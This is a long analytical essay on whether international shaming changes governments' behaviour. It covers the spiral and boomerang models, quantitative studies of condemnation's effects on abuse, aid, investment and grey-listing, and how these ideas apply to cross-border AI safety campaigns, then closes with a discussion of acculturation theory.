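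Continued pressure, together with courts and ministries that can make the police obey, moves a country from the fourth phase to the fifth, rule-consistent behaviour. In this phase, officials follow the rule routinely, and the government no longer has to spend effort defending its record. Chile reached this phase slowly. Disappearances as state policy ended with the dictatorship, but Pinochet commanded the army until 1998, and an amnesty he had decreed in 1978 protected many officers for years.

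Tunisia started more promisingly but stalled. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali took power in 1987, released political prisoners and ratified the Convention Against Torture the next year. On paper, he had almost reached the fourth phase. But in the early 1990s his police imprisoned and tortured thousands of Islamists. He set up official human rights bodies to answer foreign questions, and a 1992 law forced the independent Tunisian League for Human Rights to suspend its work. European governments had leverage but also wanted his help against Islamists and on migration, and the European Union signed an association agreement with his government in 1995. Ben Ali kept making small concessions until an uprising removed him in January 2011.

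### How a concession can trap a government

A government in denial says that torture in its prisons is no concern of foreigners. After a concession, it may instead say that it does not torture or that it has punished the guards who did. Its critics then have to show only that torture continues, not that it is wrong.

People at home can also quote the concession. An activist who demands that the government keep its own promise is harder to portray as a foreign agent than one who demands that it obey Amnesty International. If the government then returns to open repression, it has broken its promise as well as the rule. The Paris experiments found a similar effect among American voters, who reacted most strongly to foreign criticism when their government had kept part of its own pledge.

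Pinochet lost power under a rule his own government had written. The 1980 constitution required a vote in 1988 on whether the junta's candidate, who turned out to be Pinochet, should rule for another eight years. About 56 per cent voted no. The constitution was far more than a concession to foreigners, but the government had staked its claim to legality on the vote, and ignoring the result in front of observers from many countries would have damaged that claim.

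A government may make such a promise because it doesn't foresee that activists could use it against the government later, or because it doesn't mind. The aid arrives this year, and the promise may not have to be kept until someone else is in power. Brewster makes this point about officials who expect to leave office soon. Ben Ali avoided being held to his promises for two decades, partly by silencing the people who could have quoted them back to him.

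### The revision of 2013

The original model explained how governments come to accept a rule in much more detail than why some of them then obey it. Risse, Ropp and Sikkink (2013) addressed this gap in *The Persistent Power of Human Rights: From Commitment to Compliance*. They no longer expected the same process to work everywhere, and identified conditions that affect whether a commitment leads to compliance.

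Compliance depends partly on regime type and statehood. Democracies should comply more readily than autocracies because they have courts, elections and a press that can hold a government to its commitments. A government with limited statehood cannot enforce its decisions in part of its territory or over some of its own forces. Shaming a president who can't control the militia achieves little, and money or training may help more. A related problem arises even in strong states when the government makes a commitment that local police, prison staff or private companies have to carry out.

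The other conditions are material and social vulnerability. A government is materially vulnerable if it depends on foreign money, trade or arms. It is socially vulnerable if it wants to belong to a group of states that condemns what it is doing. A rich or powerful state that does not care about membership can stay in denial for a long time. The United States after 2001 fit the original model poorly because it was a democracy with strong institutions and had ratified the Convention Against Torture, yet it tortured detainees.

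These conditions make the theory more accurate but harder to refute. Five conditions that can each be high or low give 32 combinations, few of which contain enough countries for a test. A researcher who already knows that a campaign failed can usually find a condition that was missing. To use the revised model fairly, researchers need to assess the conditions before looking at the result.

### Testing the theory on many countries

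Chile is a famous success, and researchers who start with famous successes will overestimate how often shaming works. Hafner-Burton (2008), in *Sticks and Stones*, instead examined 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She gave each country a yearly score from 0 to 3 for how many of three sources had criticised it: Amnesty International, the press (*Newsweek* and *The Economist*), and the UN Commission on Human Rights.

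She then looked at political terror (killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment), on a scale from 0 to 8, and at abuses of political rights, such as rigged elections, on a scale from 0 to 6. She controlled for each country's earlier abuses, wealth, population, wars and treaty commitments, and for whether it was a democracy. The estimates below are the change in abuse associated with one more type of critic.

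| Time after the criticism | Political terror (0 to 8) | Abuses of political rights (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| One year | +0.055, not significant | −0.019, not significant |
| Five years | +0.206, significant | −0.071, borderline |
| Ten years | Positive, not significant | Negative, not significant |

If each extra critic adds the same amount, a country criticised by all three critics would, after five years, score about 0.62 higher on terror and about 0.21 lower on abuses of political rights than a country criticised by none. The rise in terror is about a quarter of the typical variation among countries (one standard deviation), and the improvement in political rights is about a tenth. Hafner-Burton also examined each kind of terror separately and found that torture and disappearances both rose in the year after criticism.

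She offers two explanations for the split. The first is that a president can pass an electoral law more easily than he can control every police station, which resembles the problem of limited statehood. The second, more sinister explanation is that a ruler who has to hold an election to satisfy foreigners may use violence against his opponents to avoid losing. During Zimbabwe's 2008 election, President Robert Mugabe's supporters beat and tortured the opposition leader Morgan Tsvangirai and persecuted his followers until he withdrew.

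The evidence that political rights improve is weaker than the article's summary suggests. The estimated improvement is larger when she accounts for how critics choose their targets, but the result is only borderline. When she compared each country with itself over time, in a smaller sample of 40 countries, the improvement disappeared in every region. The rise in terror appeared under both of her methods only in the Americas.

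The rise in terror may also partly reflect better reporting of abuses rather than worse behaviour. Her measure comes from US State Department reports, and officials who read Amnesty's documents may learn of abuses they would otherwise have missed. Critics do not choose their targets by severity alone, either. In 2000, eleven countries had the worst possible score for terror, but only three of them (China, Russia and Sierra Leone) were among Amnesty's ten main targets. Those ten also included the United States and the United Kingdom.

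In *Shaming and Blaming*, Murdie and Davis (2012) asked whether the result depends on who else joins in, which is closer to what the boomerang pattern predicts. They used data from Reuters news reports on what more than 400 international human rights groups did and to whom. For example, the data recorded that Human Rights Watch made a demand of the Macedonian government on 1 November 2001. The sample covered about 130 states between 1992 and 2004, or roughly 1,300 country-years.

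Their argument is about combinations, and a simplified version looks like this:

improvement = a × shaming + b × (shaming × local groups) + c × (shaming × foreign pressure)

If a country has no local groups and faces no foreign pressure, only the first term, a, is left. According to their summary for OpenGlobalRights, shaming by rights groups alone brought no improvement, so a is about zero. Protection from abuses such as torture and killing improved when there were also local rights groups or pressure from other governments, international organisations or individuals, and it improved most when there were both. Foreign pressure mattered more than local groups, and could work even in countries with no local branch of a rights group.

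That is encouraging for activists whose government has closed the country to outsiders, but it fits poorly with Hafner-Burton's results. Her score included condemnation by a UN body, a form of outside pressure, and she found no fall in torture. The two studies cover different years and count pressure differently. Foreign governments also choose when to join a campaign. If they join when a regime already looks ready to give way, the combination will look more effective than it is.

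Pressure from local activists has its own risks. Murdie and Bhasin rank the activities of foreign rights groups from least to most commitment: criticism from abroad, local volunteers, and a permanent office. Local people may never hear the criticism from abroad. Some of these activities were associated with more nonviolent protest, and those requiring the most commitment were also associated with more violent protest. The groups mean to support peaceful activists, but their presence can also encourage people who use violence, and a frightened government may respond with the kind of violence that Hafner-Burton measured.

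Murdie and Peksen (2015), in *Women's rights INGO shaming and the government respect for women's rights*, found that criticism from women's rights groups was likely to improve women's economic and social rights but had no discernible effect on their political rights. They suggest that governments under pressure grant the rights that do not threaten their own power. Tactical concessions should produce this pattern. It fits less well with Hafner-Burton's finding on elections, unless rulers expected to win the elections she counted.

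Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, used data on repression from 1976 to 1999 to argue that governments often ratify human rights treaties for show, and sometimes behave worse afterwards. But they also argued that the same treaties help to make human rights legitimate around the world, and that links to global civil society improve governments' behaviour. They called this the "paradox of empty promises". A treaty that a government ratified without intending to comply may therefore still become useful to activists later.

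The average improvement that Simmons found after ratification looks more encouraging, but it could include countries that did not improve at all. In *Justice Lost!*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007) point to growing evidence that human rights law works best in stable or consolidating democracies. Simmons's results also suggest that activists can do little with a treaty where a dictator is secure.

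### AI campaigns that cross borders

Several campaigns on AI now work across borders. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist Maria Ressa announced during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations initially supported it. A month later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, has national groups that lobby and protest for a halt to training the most advanced AI systems. Stop Killer Robots, an older coalition of more than 250 organisations, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons.

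Activists have enough people and foreign contacts, but the boomerang pattern, in which foreign allies press the activists' own government, has other requirements. There must also be victims, a rule to appeal to, a government that blocks activists from influencing it directly, and a foreign government with leverage over it.

Keck and Sikkink found that campaigns do best when vulnerable people suffer bodily harm and a short chain of causes links that harm to someone responsible. The catastrophes that the superintelligence statement warns about have not happened, so campaigners have no victims to point to. Other harms from AI do have identifiable victims. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued its developer OpenAI in an American court. His father then testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Their complaint was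 against a company, and they needed no foreign ally to make it heard. Victims of an autonomous weapon would fit the pattern better, because a state would have fired it.

AI campaigners also have few agreed norms to cite. A campaign against torture can cite a treaty that most states have ratified, whereas the Red Lines campaign is still asking for the rule it would like to enforce. It can practise information and symbolic politics, but it has little to hold most governments to. Campaigners can sometimes invoke specific promises instead. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety commitment it had made at the Seoul AI summit the year before. The company had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing safety information about it. Google said that it was keeping its commitments. This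 was accountability politics, but the promise was again a company's rather than a government's.

The analogy is weakest on blocked access. Activists in London or San Francisco can lobby legislators, sue companies and protest outside their offices, and so can AI employees who object to their own employer's work. They may lose to better-funded opponents, but they can still make their case. Activists in China have much less access, and working with a foreign group would also be much harder and more dangerous for them. At present, the countries with the most AI activists are those where activists least need a boomerang.

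Activists concerned with frontier AI would often most like to influence the American government, since many of the leading developers are in the United States. Activists in Argentina and Chile used American aid and credit as leverage against weaker governments, but it is unclear who could put similar pressure on the United States. The European Union can make access to its market conditional on its rules, but that affects companies first. Smaller states that depend on American chips or Chinese investment are more exposed to pressure, though they develop few frontier systems. The states that matter most for frontier AI therefore have the least of what the 2013 revision calls material vulnerability, so activists have to rely on whatever social vulnerability they can find.

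*Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes a different pattern that may suit AI better, in which campaigns begin with international groups rather than local ones. When these groups meet a blockage in an international body, they start a transnational campaign, and advocacy flows from the international level to the local level and back. The Red Lines campaign could work like this if national groups persuaded their own governments to support an agreement at the United Nations. Its weakness would be that a campaign begun abroad has to find local activists afterwards who can claim to speak for people in their country, whereas the ordinary boomerang starts with them.

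If Murdie and Davis's results on torture also apply to technology, which nobody has tested, statements by campaign groups will achieve little until governments repeat them or local groups take them up. Britain shows how a local group can press a government to keep its own promise. The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising in its manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In December 2025, with no such bill before Parliament, more than 100 parliamentarians backed a campaign by ControlAI, a London-based group, for binding rules.

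## Does condemnation reduce aid, loans and investment?

The activists in Argentina and Chile had foreign allies who could withhold military aid and export credit. Many other governments also depend on money from abroad, so criticism could cost them money if donors, lenders and investors respond by pulling back. Researchers have looked for such losses in records of foreign aid, World Bank loans, cross-border banking and foreign direct investment (buying a lasting stake, usually at least 10 per cent, in a business in another country).

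### Why a lender or investor would react

Investors can learn from criticism about risks they did not know about. For example, a report that police are torturing opposition leaders may be the first sign of unrest that could close a factory or lead the government to default.

Condemnation can also give a lender political cover to lend less. The World Bank's founding rules require it to ignore a borrower's political character, so officials there who want to reduce lending to a violent government need a justification from elsewhere, such as a UN resolution.

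A resolution may also show that a government has few allies. Vadlamannati, Janz and Berntsen call this the outcast effect in *Human Rights Shaming and FDI*. Members of the UN's human rights bodies tend to protect their allies, so a condemned government evidently had too few to block the resolution. Investors may conclude that sanctions are coming, or that the country will get poor terms in trade and investment agreements.

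Investors also have reputations to protect. A clothing company doesn't want shoppers to associate its shirts with a military regime. Vadlamannati and colleagues expect UN resolutions to embarrass investors more than complaints from campaign groups do, because the UN condemns only the most severe cases. They call this the bottleneck effect.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If lenders want information, a well-documented record of abuse should reduce a government's funding about as much as a resolution does. If they want political justification for withholding money, or are looking for signs that the government is isolated, the vote itself should matter. If companies worry about their own reputations, clothing brands should leave a country before mining companies do.

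### Loans from the World Bank and aid from governments

Lebovic and Voeten (2009), in *The Cost of Shame*, studied resolutions of the UN Commission on Human Rights, a body of 53 member states that the Human Rights Council replaced in 2006. After the commission condemned a country, multilateral lenders (institutions that many states own jointly), particularly the World Bank, gave it considerably less aid. The total aid it received directly from individual governments (bilateral aid) did not change.

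Governments often have little incentive to punish an abusive state on their own. A donor that cuts off aid may lose an air base or contracts for its companies, while another donor takes its place. At the World Bank, members share these losses, and a government can support a cut there while continuing its own aid. Dietrich and Murdie (2017), in *Human Rights Shaming Through INGOs and Foreign Aid Delivery*, interpret the result as donors pressing international organisations to punish abusers while their own aid continues.

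Lebovic and Voeten also found that multilateral lenders reacted to the commission's votes, while measures of how badly a government treated its people had no separate effect on aid. This suggests that the resolutions mattered more as political cover for lenders than as information about abuse, although Lebovic and Voeten believe they provided both.

An unchanged total can hide large changes for individual countries. Esarey and DeMeritt (2017), in *Political Context and the Consequences of Naming and Shaming*, grouped countries by how much aid they had previously received. After a UN condemnation, countries that had received little aid got less, while those that had received a lot got the same amount or more.

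Suppose the UN condemns ten countries. Nine of them receive $20 million each and lose a quarter of it, or $45 million altogether. The tenth, which hosts a donor's naval base, receives $1 billion and gains $45 million. Total aid has not changed, but nine of the ten governments have paid heavily for the criticism. (These figures are invented.)

Esarey and DeMeritt use the size of past aid to measure how much donors want from a country politically, reasoning that a government with more to offer can bargain for more aid. The measure is rough, because a very poor country may receive a lot of aid without having anything to trade. Still, Nielsen reached a compatible conclusion in *Rewarding Human Rights?*, which studied aid to 118 developing countries between 1981 and 2004. Donors usually imposed aid sanctions on repressive states that were not close political allies when the abuses hurt the donors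 and were widely publicised.

In Esarey and DeMeritt's study, criticism from campaign groups did not reduce total bilateral aid. In Rice University's *Shaming a country for human rights abuse can have varying results* (2016), they suggest that donors may take a UN body more seriously because several states must reach its decisions through an open political process.

### Aid that goes around the government

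A donor that wants to punish a government without hurting its people can send the money through charities, companies or international organisations instead. Researchers call this bypass aid. Dietrich and Murdie examined how the rich countries of the OECD delivered aid between 2004 and 2010. Across all pairs of donor and recipient, an average of 56 per cent of aid bypassed the recipient's government. The share rose to 60 per cent if a human rights group had shamed the country once in a year, and to 63 per cent if it had been shamed three times.

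Whether the government loses anything depends on where the extra bypass money comes from. Suppose a donor gives $100 million, of which $44 million goes to the government and $56 million bypasses it. If the total stays the same and the bypass share rises to 63 per cent, the government receives $37 million, a loss of 16 per cent. But the bypass share would also rise to 63 per cent if the donor still gave the government $44 million and gave charities about $19 million more.

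Dietrich and Murdie's results are closer to the second case, since they found more bypass aid after shaming but no systematic fall in aid to governments. Donors seem to respond similarly to UN condemnation, sending more money through non-governmental organisations and leaving government-to-government aid in place. The pattern may be continuing, since *Addressing Donors' Dilemma*, a 2026 conference paper, also finds a larger share of bypass aid where shaming is more common. It also finds a larger share of aid for improving governance.

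A ruler may dislike bypass aid even if his budget is intact, because he can't hand out the jobs and contracts that come with the aid. Losing that control is a smaller penalty than losing the money, and he may even benefit if a foreign charity pays for clinics that he would otherwise have had to fund.

Smaller donors respond most clearly to condemnation. A Swedish official told Dietrich and Murdie that when campaign groups go after dictators in the national newspaper, "we feel direct pressure to act". The five donors that Dietrich and Murdie class as major powers (the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Japan) showed no systematic response. In 2012, for example, the deputy chairman of a German parliamentary committee said he would pay Ethiopia's government only after a significant improvement in human rights. By 2014, German aid had shifted only marginally towards other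 channels.

A direct test did not confirm that major and minor powers respond differently to condemnation as donors. Dietrich and Murdie attribute this to wide variation among the major powers. The safest conclusion is that minor donors respond and that the behaviour of major donors is hard to predict.

### Foreign investors

In 1992 the UN Commission on Human Rights criticised Myanmar's military government. Three months later the jeans company Levi Strauss left the country, saying it could not do business there without directly supporting the regime. The commission adopted further resolutions, and after the one in 1996 Liz Claiborne, Eddie Bauer, Macy's and the oil company Texaco also withdrew. Unocal, a Californian energy company, stayed longer, and the *New York Times* called it a "shameful exception".

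Most of the companies that left sold directly to shoppers, which is consistent with companies leaving to protect their reputations. But the UN was only one source of pressure. Newspapers were attacking the same companies, and in 1997 the United States banned new American investment in Myanmar, which some firms may have anticipated.

Colin Barry, Chad Clay and Michael Flynn counted how often Reuters reported human rights groups criticising the governments of developing countries between 1994 and 2004. They found that more criticism was associated with less foreign investment. Flynn called this "a hopeful finding" in Binghamton University's *Political scientist tracks human rights*.

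Vadlamannati and colleagues studied 165 countries over a longer period, from 1977 to 2013. UN human rights bodies condemned 38 countries in those years. In the year after a resolution, foreign direct investment was about 49 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. A one-standard-deviation worsening of the abuse itself was associated with a fall of only 15 per cent. When they controlled for the previous year's investment, the effect of a resolution remained statistically significant but the effect of abuse did not.

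The UN's milder steps, such as a confidential discussion or a critical statement from the chair, had no detectable effect. Like Lebovic and Voeten's result on aid, this suggests that outsiders react to the public vote more than to the facts behind it.

Criticism by campaign groups also had no significant effect in this study, which seems to contradict Barry, Clay and Flynn. Part of the explanation may be that Vadlamannati and colleagues estimated the effects of campaign groups and UN resolutions together. Campaign groups lobby the UN for resolutions, so if a group's complaint leads to a resolution that deters investors, the analysis attributes the whole loss to the UN. Barry, Clay and Flynn also counted only criticism that Reuters had reported, which left out criticism that people were less likely to hear about.

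The effect of UN resolutions depended heavily on publicity. Vadlamannati and colleagues counted *New York Times* articles about human rights abuse in each country and estimated the effect of a resolution at different levels of coverage.

| Articles about abuse in the country that year | Fall in investment, as reported | Fall after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not significant | – |
| 20 | 41% | 34% |
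| 40 | 86% | 58% |
| About 330 (the highest in the data) | 145% | 77% |

The last reported figure looks impossible. It probably arises because the researchers measured investment on a logarithmic scale and then read the estimates directly as percentages. That is accurate for small changes but exaggerates large falls. If b is the estimated drop on the logarithmic scale, the fall in investment is approximately:

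fall = 1 − e^(−b)

The third column applies this formula. If the researchers read their main estimate the same way, the average loss after a resolution is closer to 39 per cent than 49 per cent. That would still be a very large loss after a non-binding resolution.

Many governments may escape this effect, however, because it was statistically significant only above about 20 articles a year, and around nine in ten observations were below that level. Condemned countries presumably get more coverage than most, so more than one in ten of them would have been above it.

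Governments may also be able to reassure investors without changing much. openDemocracy's *Are human rights treaties a “reputational umbrella” for foreign investment?* reports research on 135 developing countries between 1982 and 2011. Human rights violations often deterred foreign investors, but when the worst violators ratified human rights treaties, companies could invest there with less risk to their reputations because they could point to the ratification.

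### Condemned countries were already different

Like other critics, the UN condemns some kinds of country more than others. Vadlamannati and colleagues found that a country's level of abuse, income, political system, openness to trade, armed conflicts and membership of the UN human rights body all helped to predict whether the UN would condemn it. Several of these factors also affect investors. Suppose investment drops by 50 per cent after a coup and a UN resolution, but by 40 per cent after similar coups that the UN ignores. The resolution then accounts for only 10 of the 50 percentage points.

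Vadlamannati and colleagues dealt with much of this by comparing each country with itself over time and by controlling for conflict, economic crises and democracy. They also adjusted for how likely each country was to face condemnation, and their main result held. But control variables don't capture everything investors notice, such as a general's threat to seize foreign property in the week before the UN vote. The true effect could therefore be smaller than the estimate.

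Selection also limits which governments the findings apply to. Research on voting in the commission found that Western democracies were unwilling to condemn their political allies, and that powerful states such as China avoided condemnation while weaker ones such as Myanmar could not. A finding about the 38 condemned countries is therefore weak evidence of how investors would react if the UN condemned a great power.

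### The grey list

To respond to condemnation over human rights, investors must act on something outside their usual business, whereas the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publishes lists that banks can use directly. Its blacklist covers the countries with the worst controls on money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and its grey list covers countries that have serious weaknesses but have agreed to correct them. The FATF does not fine grey-listed countries or order banks to stop dealing with them.

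Banks may still pull back, because regulators can punish a bank that handles criminal money. When a country joins the list, a bank may check payments from it more closely, charge more for the extra work, or decide that a small market is no longer worth the trouble. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), by the political scientist Julia Morse, argues that this gives governments a reason to change their laws, provided that markets trust the assessor and the countries compete for capital. In a talk at UCLA, Morse said that listed countries face delayed payments and higher costs. (Country rankings such as the World Bank's former Doing Business index also tried to influence governments by comparing them publicly.)

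Estimates of the damage differ widely. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, found a large and statistically significant fall in capital inflows, usually quoted as 7.6 per cent of GDP. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* found that banking and capital inflows fell by between 1.3 and 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $50 billion a quarter, that is a loss of between $0.65 billion and $1.3 billion each quarter. At 7.6 per cent, the loss would be $3.8 billion.

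The second study addresses the selection problem by comparing inflows just before and just after the FATF announces a listing. Listed countries already have weak controls, but those controls do not suddenly get worse on the day of the announcement. The study found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This method, called regression discontinuity in time, can give a wrong estimate if other important news arrives on the same day. It can also miss part of the effect if banks expect the listing and withdraw early.

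In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, a work in progress, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) say their results confirm earlier doubts that markets explain the list's influence, and they discuss other explanations. A government might comply because its finance ministry dislikes being on a list with badly run states, or because it fears a market reaction that never comes.

The United Arab Emirates shows how hard it is to tell these apart. The FATF put it on the grey list in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after the government had strengthened its controls. Foreign direct investment in the Emirates rose in both 2022 and 2023. It might have risen faster without the listing, and the listing may have affected bank payments more than investment in businesses. But the government wanted to get off the list even though the country had plenty of capital, including some of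 the world's largest investment funds.

### Could investors penalise the United States or China?

The threat of losing aid or World Bank loans is unlikely to change AI policy in the United States or China, the states with the most advanced AI. The United States is the World Bank's largest shareholder and gives aid instead of receiving it. China borrowed modest sums from the World Bank into the 2020s but is also one of the largest lenders to poorer countries.

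The American and Chinese governments both sell bonds, and even a very small reaction from bondholders would be expensive. A government that paid one hundredth of a percentage point more on $1 trillion of borrowing would pay an extra $100 million a year. However, bondholders mostly care about inflation and repayment, and they learn little about either from a foreign complaint about untested AI models. Central banks also hold American government bonds because they can sell large amounts quickly, which they can do with few other assets. China's government borrows mainly from its own banks and other domestic investors, so foreign bondholders have less lending to withhold.

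Shareholders might reward the conduct that critics dislike. If a state lets companies release powerful models without outside testing, those companies can sell them sooner, and investors may expect higher profits. The "cares" term in the formula from the start would then be negative. Investors would see things differently if they expected an accident that led to lawsuits or sudden strict regulation. Foreign customers could also hurt AI companies, though not necessarily the home government.

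Investors react to governments' AI policies when profits are at stake. In April 2025, Nvidia said that new American restrictions on selling its H20 chips to China would lead to charges of about $5.5 billion, and its shares fell by around 7 per cent the next day. Investors were responding to lost sales, not judging how the United States had behaved, and the loss fell on Nvidia's shareholders.

Some Chinese AI companies have also found it harder to raise foreign capital, mainly because the US government restricted American investment in them. In December 2021 the US Treasury barred Americans from buying shares in SenseTime, a Chinese facial recognition company, for allegedly helping to surveil Uyghurs. SenseTime postponed its Hong Kong stock market listing, found more money from Chinese investors, and raised about $740 million before the end of the month. Since January 2025, wider American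 rules have prohibited some investments in Chinese AI and required investors to report others. Criticism of China's surveillance may have made such rules easier to adopt, but the rules themselves kept American money out. The SenseTime case also suggests that a state with enough domestic capital can replace much of the investment that foreigners withhold.

Sovereign wealth funds, which invest money on behalf of states, may be reluctant to act even when they have ethical rules, because many have a financial interest in American technology companies. Norway's fund, the largest, can exclude companies that contribute to serious human rights violations. In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended these exclusions while the government reviewed the rules, partly from concern that the fund might have to sell its holdings in the largest American technology companies. Those companies made up so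 much of the fund that excluding them would have been costly for Norway. Gulf funds have bought stakes in American AI developers and have an even clearer interest in those companies' growth.

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have found that investors charge a state more to borrow, or invest less in it, because they disapprove of its AI conduct. Such an effect would be hard to detect. A researcher could compare bond yields just before and after a public condemnation, as the Inter-American Development Bank's study compared inflows around a grey-listing, but other news about technology and interest rates could also move yields on those days. Also, no recognised body regularly issues judgements on how states handle frontier AI.

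States that borrow abroad, or that need foreign money to build data centres, are more exposed. An AI equivalent of the grey list could worry them if it had published standards, assessors whom investors trusted, and a clear way to get off it. Banks would also need their own reason to act on it. They watch the FATF's lists partly because regulators can fine them for handling criminal money, but no comparable rule stops them from lending to a government with weak AI controls.

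## Do officials change course to keep the respect of their foreign counterparts?

Finance ministry officials may want their country off the grey list even if no bank reacts to the listing, because they lose some respect among the foreign colleagues they regularly meet, whose countries are not listed. They may change a policy to regain that respect.

### Paying, persuading and fitting in

The legal scholars Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks built a theory around this kind of pressure. Their paper *How to Influence States* (2004) distinguishes three mechanisms by which states influence one another: coercion, persuasion and acculturation. They later renamed coercion "material inducement", which is a better name because it covers rewards as well as punishments. Under persuasion, officials weigh the arguments for a policy and decide it is right. Acculturation means adopting the behaviour of a reference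 group because of social pressure, without being persuaded or materially induced.

All three explanations could explain Britain's slow acceptance of the Genocide Convention. Britain nearly voted against the treaty when the UN General Assembly adopted it in 1948, and did not ratify it until 1970. The legal historian Brian Simpson reconstructed these decisions from British archives, and *Do States Socialize?* (Alvarez 2005) used his account to test the theory.

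If material pressure had driven the decision, the archives would show an ally making trade or defence conditional on ratification. A sceptic who thinks only such pressures matter would object that the treaty required little of Britain. Between 1970 and the time Alvarez wrote, Britain had received one extradition request under it, for Augusto Pinochet, and the genocide charges in that case were eventually dropped.

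Evidence of persuasion would be officials changing their minds about the treaty. Many at first thought it useless against genocidal regimes and a nuisance for law-abiding ones. Jewish organisations pressed for it, and a Jewish member of Parliament would not drop the matter.

Most of the evidence for acculturation is about embarrassment. In December 1948 the attorney general, Hartley Shawcross, warned the foreign secretary that if Britain did not vote for the treaty it would be in a minority with "the Slav States and South Africa". Supporters of ratification later argued that it had become too damaging for Britain to remain among the last holdouts, alongside apartheid South Africa.

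Goodman and Jinks (2005), in *International Law and State Socialization*, treat the Shawcross telegram as a good example of acculturation, since it is about Britain's place in the world rather than the merits of banning genocide. But Shawcross also expected criticism at home, and he thought it would be "justified", which suggests he had considered the merits. A government memorandum of 1952 warned that staying out would give the Communists useful propaganda, which is closer to a calculation of national interest. Officials can at the same time want to fit in, agree with the rule and weigh the national interest, so even good archives may not show which motive mattered most.

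### Why people conform

Goodman and Jinks, who took the idea from sociology and social psychology, describe two kinds of pressure. Cognitive pressure is the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with what they say or how they see themselves. They can relieve it by changing either side of the conflict. A delegate who tells a committee every spring that her country supports independent prison inspections may eventually come to believe in them.

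A group exerts social pressure through approval, ridicule or exclusion. If colleagues stop showing a delegate their early drafts, he is worse off even if his country's trade is unaffected. In Guzman's theory, disapproval matters only through its effect on later negotiations, but under social pressure the disapproval is itself a penalty.

People are more likely to conform when the group matters to them, when they are often exposed to it and when it is large. Goodman and Jinks use this to give advice about designing international agreements. If an agreement works by giving its members trade or aid, it makes sense to admit only states that qualify, because exclusion is the punishment. If it works by acculturation, membership should be broad, because a state with a poor record is not exposed to the group's habits while it is outside.

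Goodman and Jinks also doubt that precise rules always help. They infer that precision may make it easier to agree on a text without increasing compliance afterwards. This is plausible if delegates who want to belong copy their colleagues, whatever the text says in detail. Stubbins Bates (2014), who reviewed their later book in *Sophisticated Constructivism in Human Rights Compliance Theory*, found their advice on precision counter-intuitive, because scholars of compliance usually see vague rules as a threat to it.

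The mechanisms can also interfere with each other. Payment can make people less willing to do something for its own sake. Persuasion can hinder acculturation because it brings disagreements into the open, while acculturation depends on emphasising what states already have in common. A campaign that threatens a government, argues with it and appeals to its wish to belong may therefore achieve less than a campaign that does only one of these.

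Broad membership has a risk that Goodman and Jinks acknowledge, which they call a "race to the middle". A simple model shows why. Suppose that five states inspect their prisons, and each year every state moves part of the way towards the group's average:

new rate = old rate + k × (group average − old rate)

Four of the states inspect 90 per cent of their prisons and one inspects 10 per cent, so the average is 74. If k is 0.25, the rates change like this (the numbers are invented):

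| Year | Four leading states | One lagging state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| 1 | 86% | 26% | 74% |
| 2 | 83% | 38% | 74% |

The lagging state improves quickly, but the leaders get worse and the average stays the same. If the leaders copied only one another, they would stay at 90 per cent, and the lagging state could eventually reach 90 too by copying them. Broad membership is therefore advisable only when newcomers follow the established members' example and the established members do not lower their standards to match the newcomers.

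### Do states conform, or do people?

Alvarez mainly objects that the theory leaves out individual people. He says that states do not feel embarrassed and that socialisation requires someone to act. In the British case, Foreign Office officials worried about the country's standing abroad, while Home Office officials worried about Parliament and about extradition requests from governments pursuing political vendettas. Each office could delay the other for years. Government lawyers raised problems with the text, and it took a new Labour government to overcome officials' resistance.

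He also doubts that officials conform without thinking. The British files are full of arguments about the treaty's advantages and disadvantages, even though it was largely symbolic. A government deciding whether to retrain its police or appoint independent inspectors would presumably weigh the consequences even more carefully. The British officials would have said they were advancing Britain's interests, so anyone who calls them mimics has to explain why they were wrong about their own reasons.

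Two more of his objections are practical. If acculturation took over twenty years to work on a law-abiding democracy, it offers little to policymakers who want results soon. And telling governments to conform to a global model, much of which Western states wrote, may strengthen the charge that human rights are a form of neocolonialism.

Goodman and Jinks agree that individuals, not states as such, are socialised, and say it remains to be discovered which individuals are socialised, in what ways and under what conditions. They accept that bureaucracy, leadership and law affect the outcome, but say these strengthen or weaken a mechanism rather than act as rival mechanisms. They also question whether the British case is a good test, since Britain accepted the ban on genocide throughout and was arguing about treaty procedure.

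They answer the objection about speed by noting that decolonisation and votes for women spread quickly, and that another twenty to forty years to build a lasting human rights culture might be acceptable. They answer the charge of neocolonialism by noting that both norms ran against the interests of powerful states, which have often adopted human rights rules late. They add that acculturation imposes less on a government than bribes or threats do.

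Once we accept that the pressure is felt by individuals, the theory has to explain which individuals feel it. A diplomat in New York may be mortified by voting almost alone at the UN, while the interior minister, who runs the prisons, has never met the colleagues whose opinion the diplomat values so much.

### Adoption on paper

A state that wants to look like its neighbours can copy their laws and ignore them in practice. Researchers call this decoupling, and Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found it to be common with human rights treaties. Goodman and Jinks treat decoupling as evidence of acculturation, because a government persuaded of a rule would follow it in practice too. But the same evidence suggests that acculturation leads governments to make promises they don't keep.

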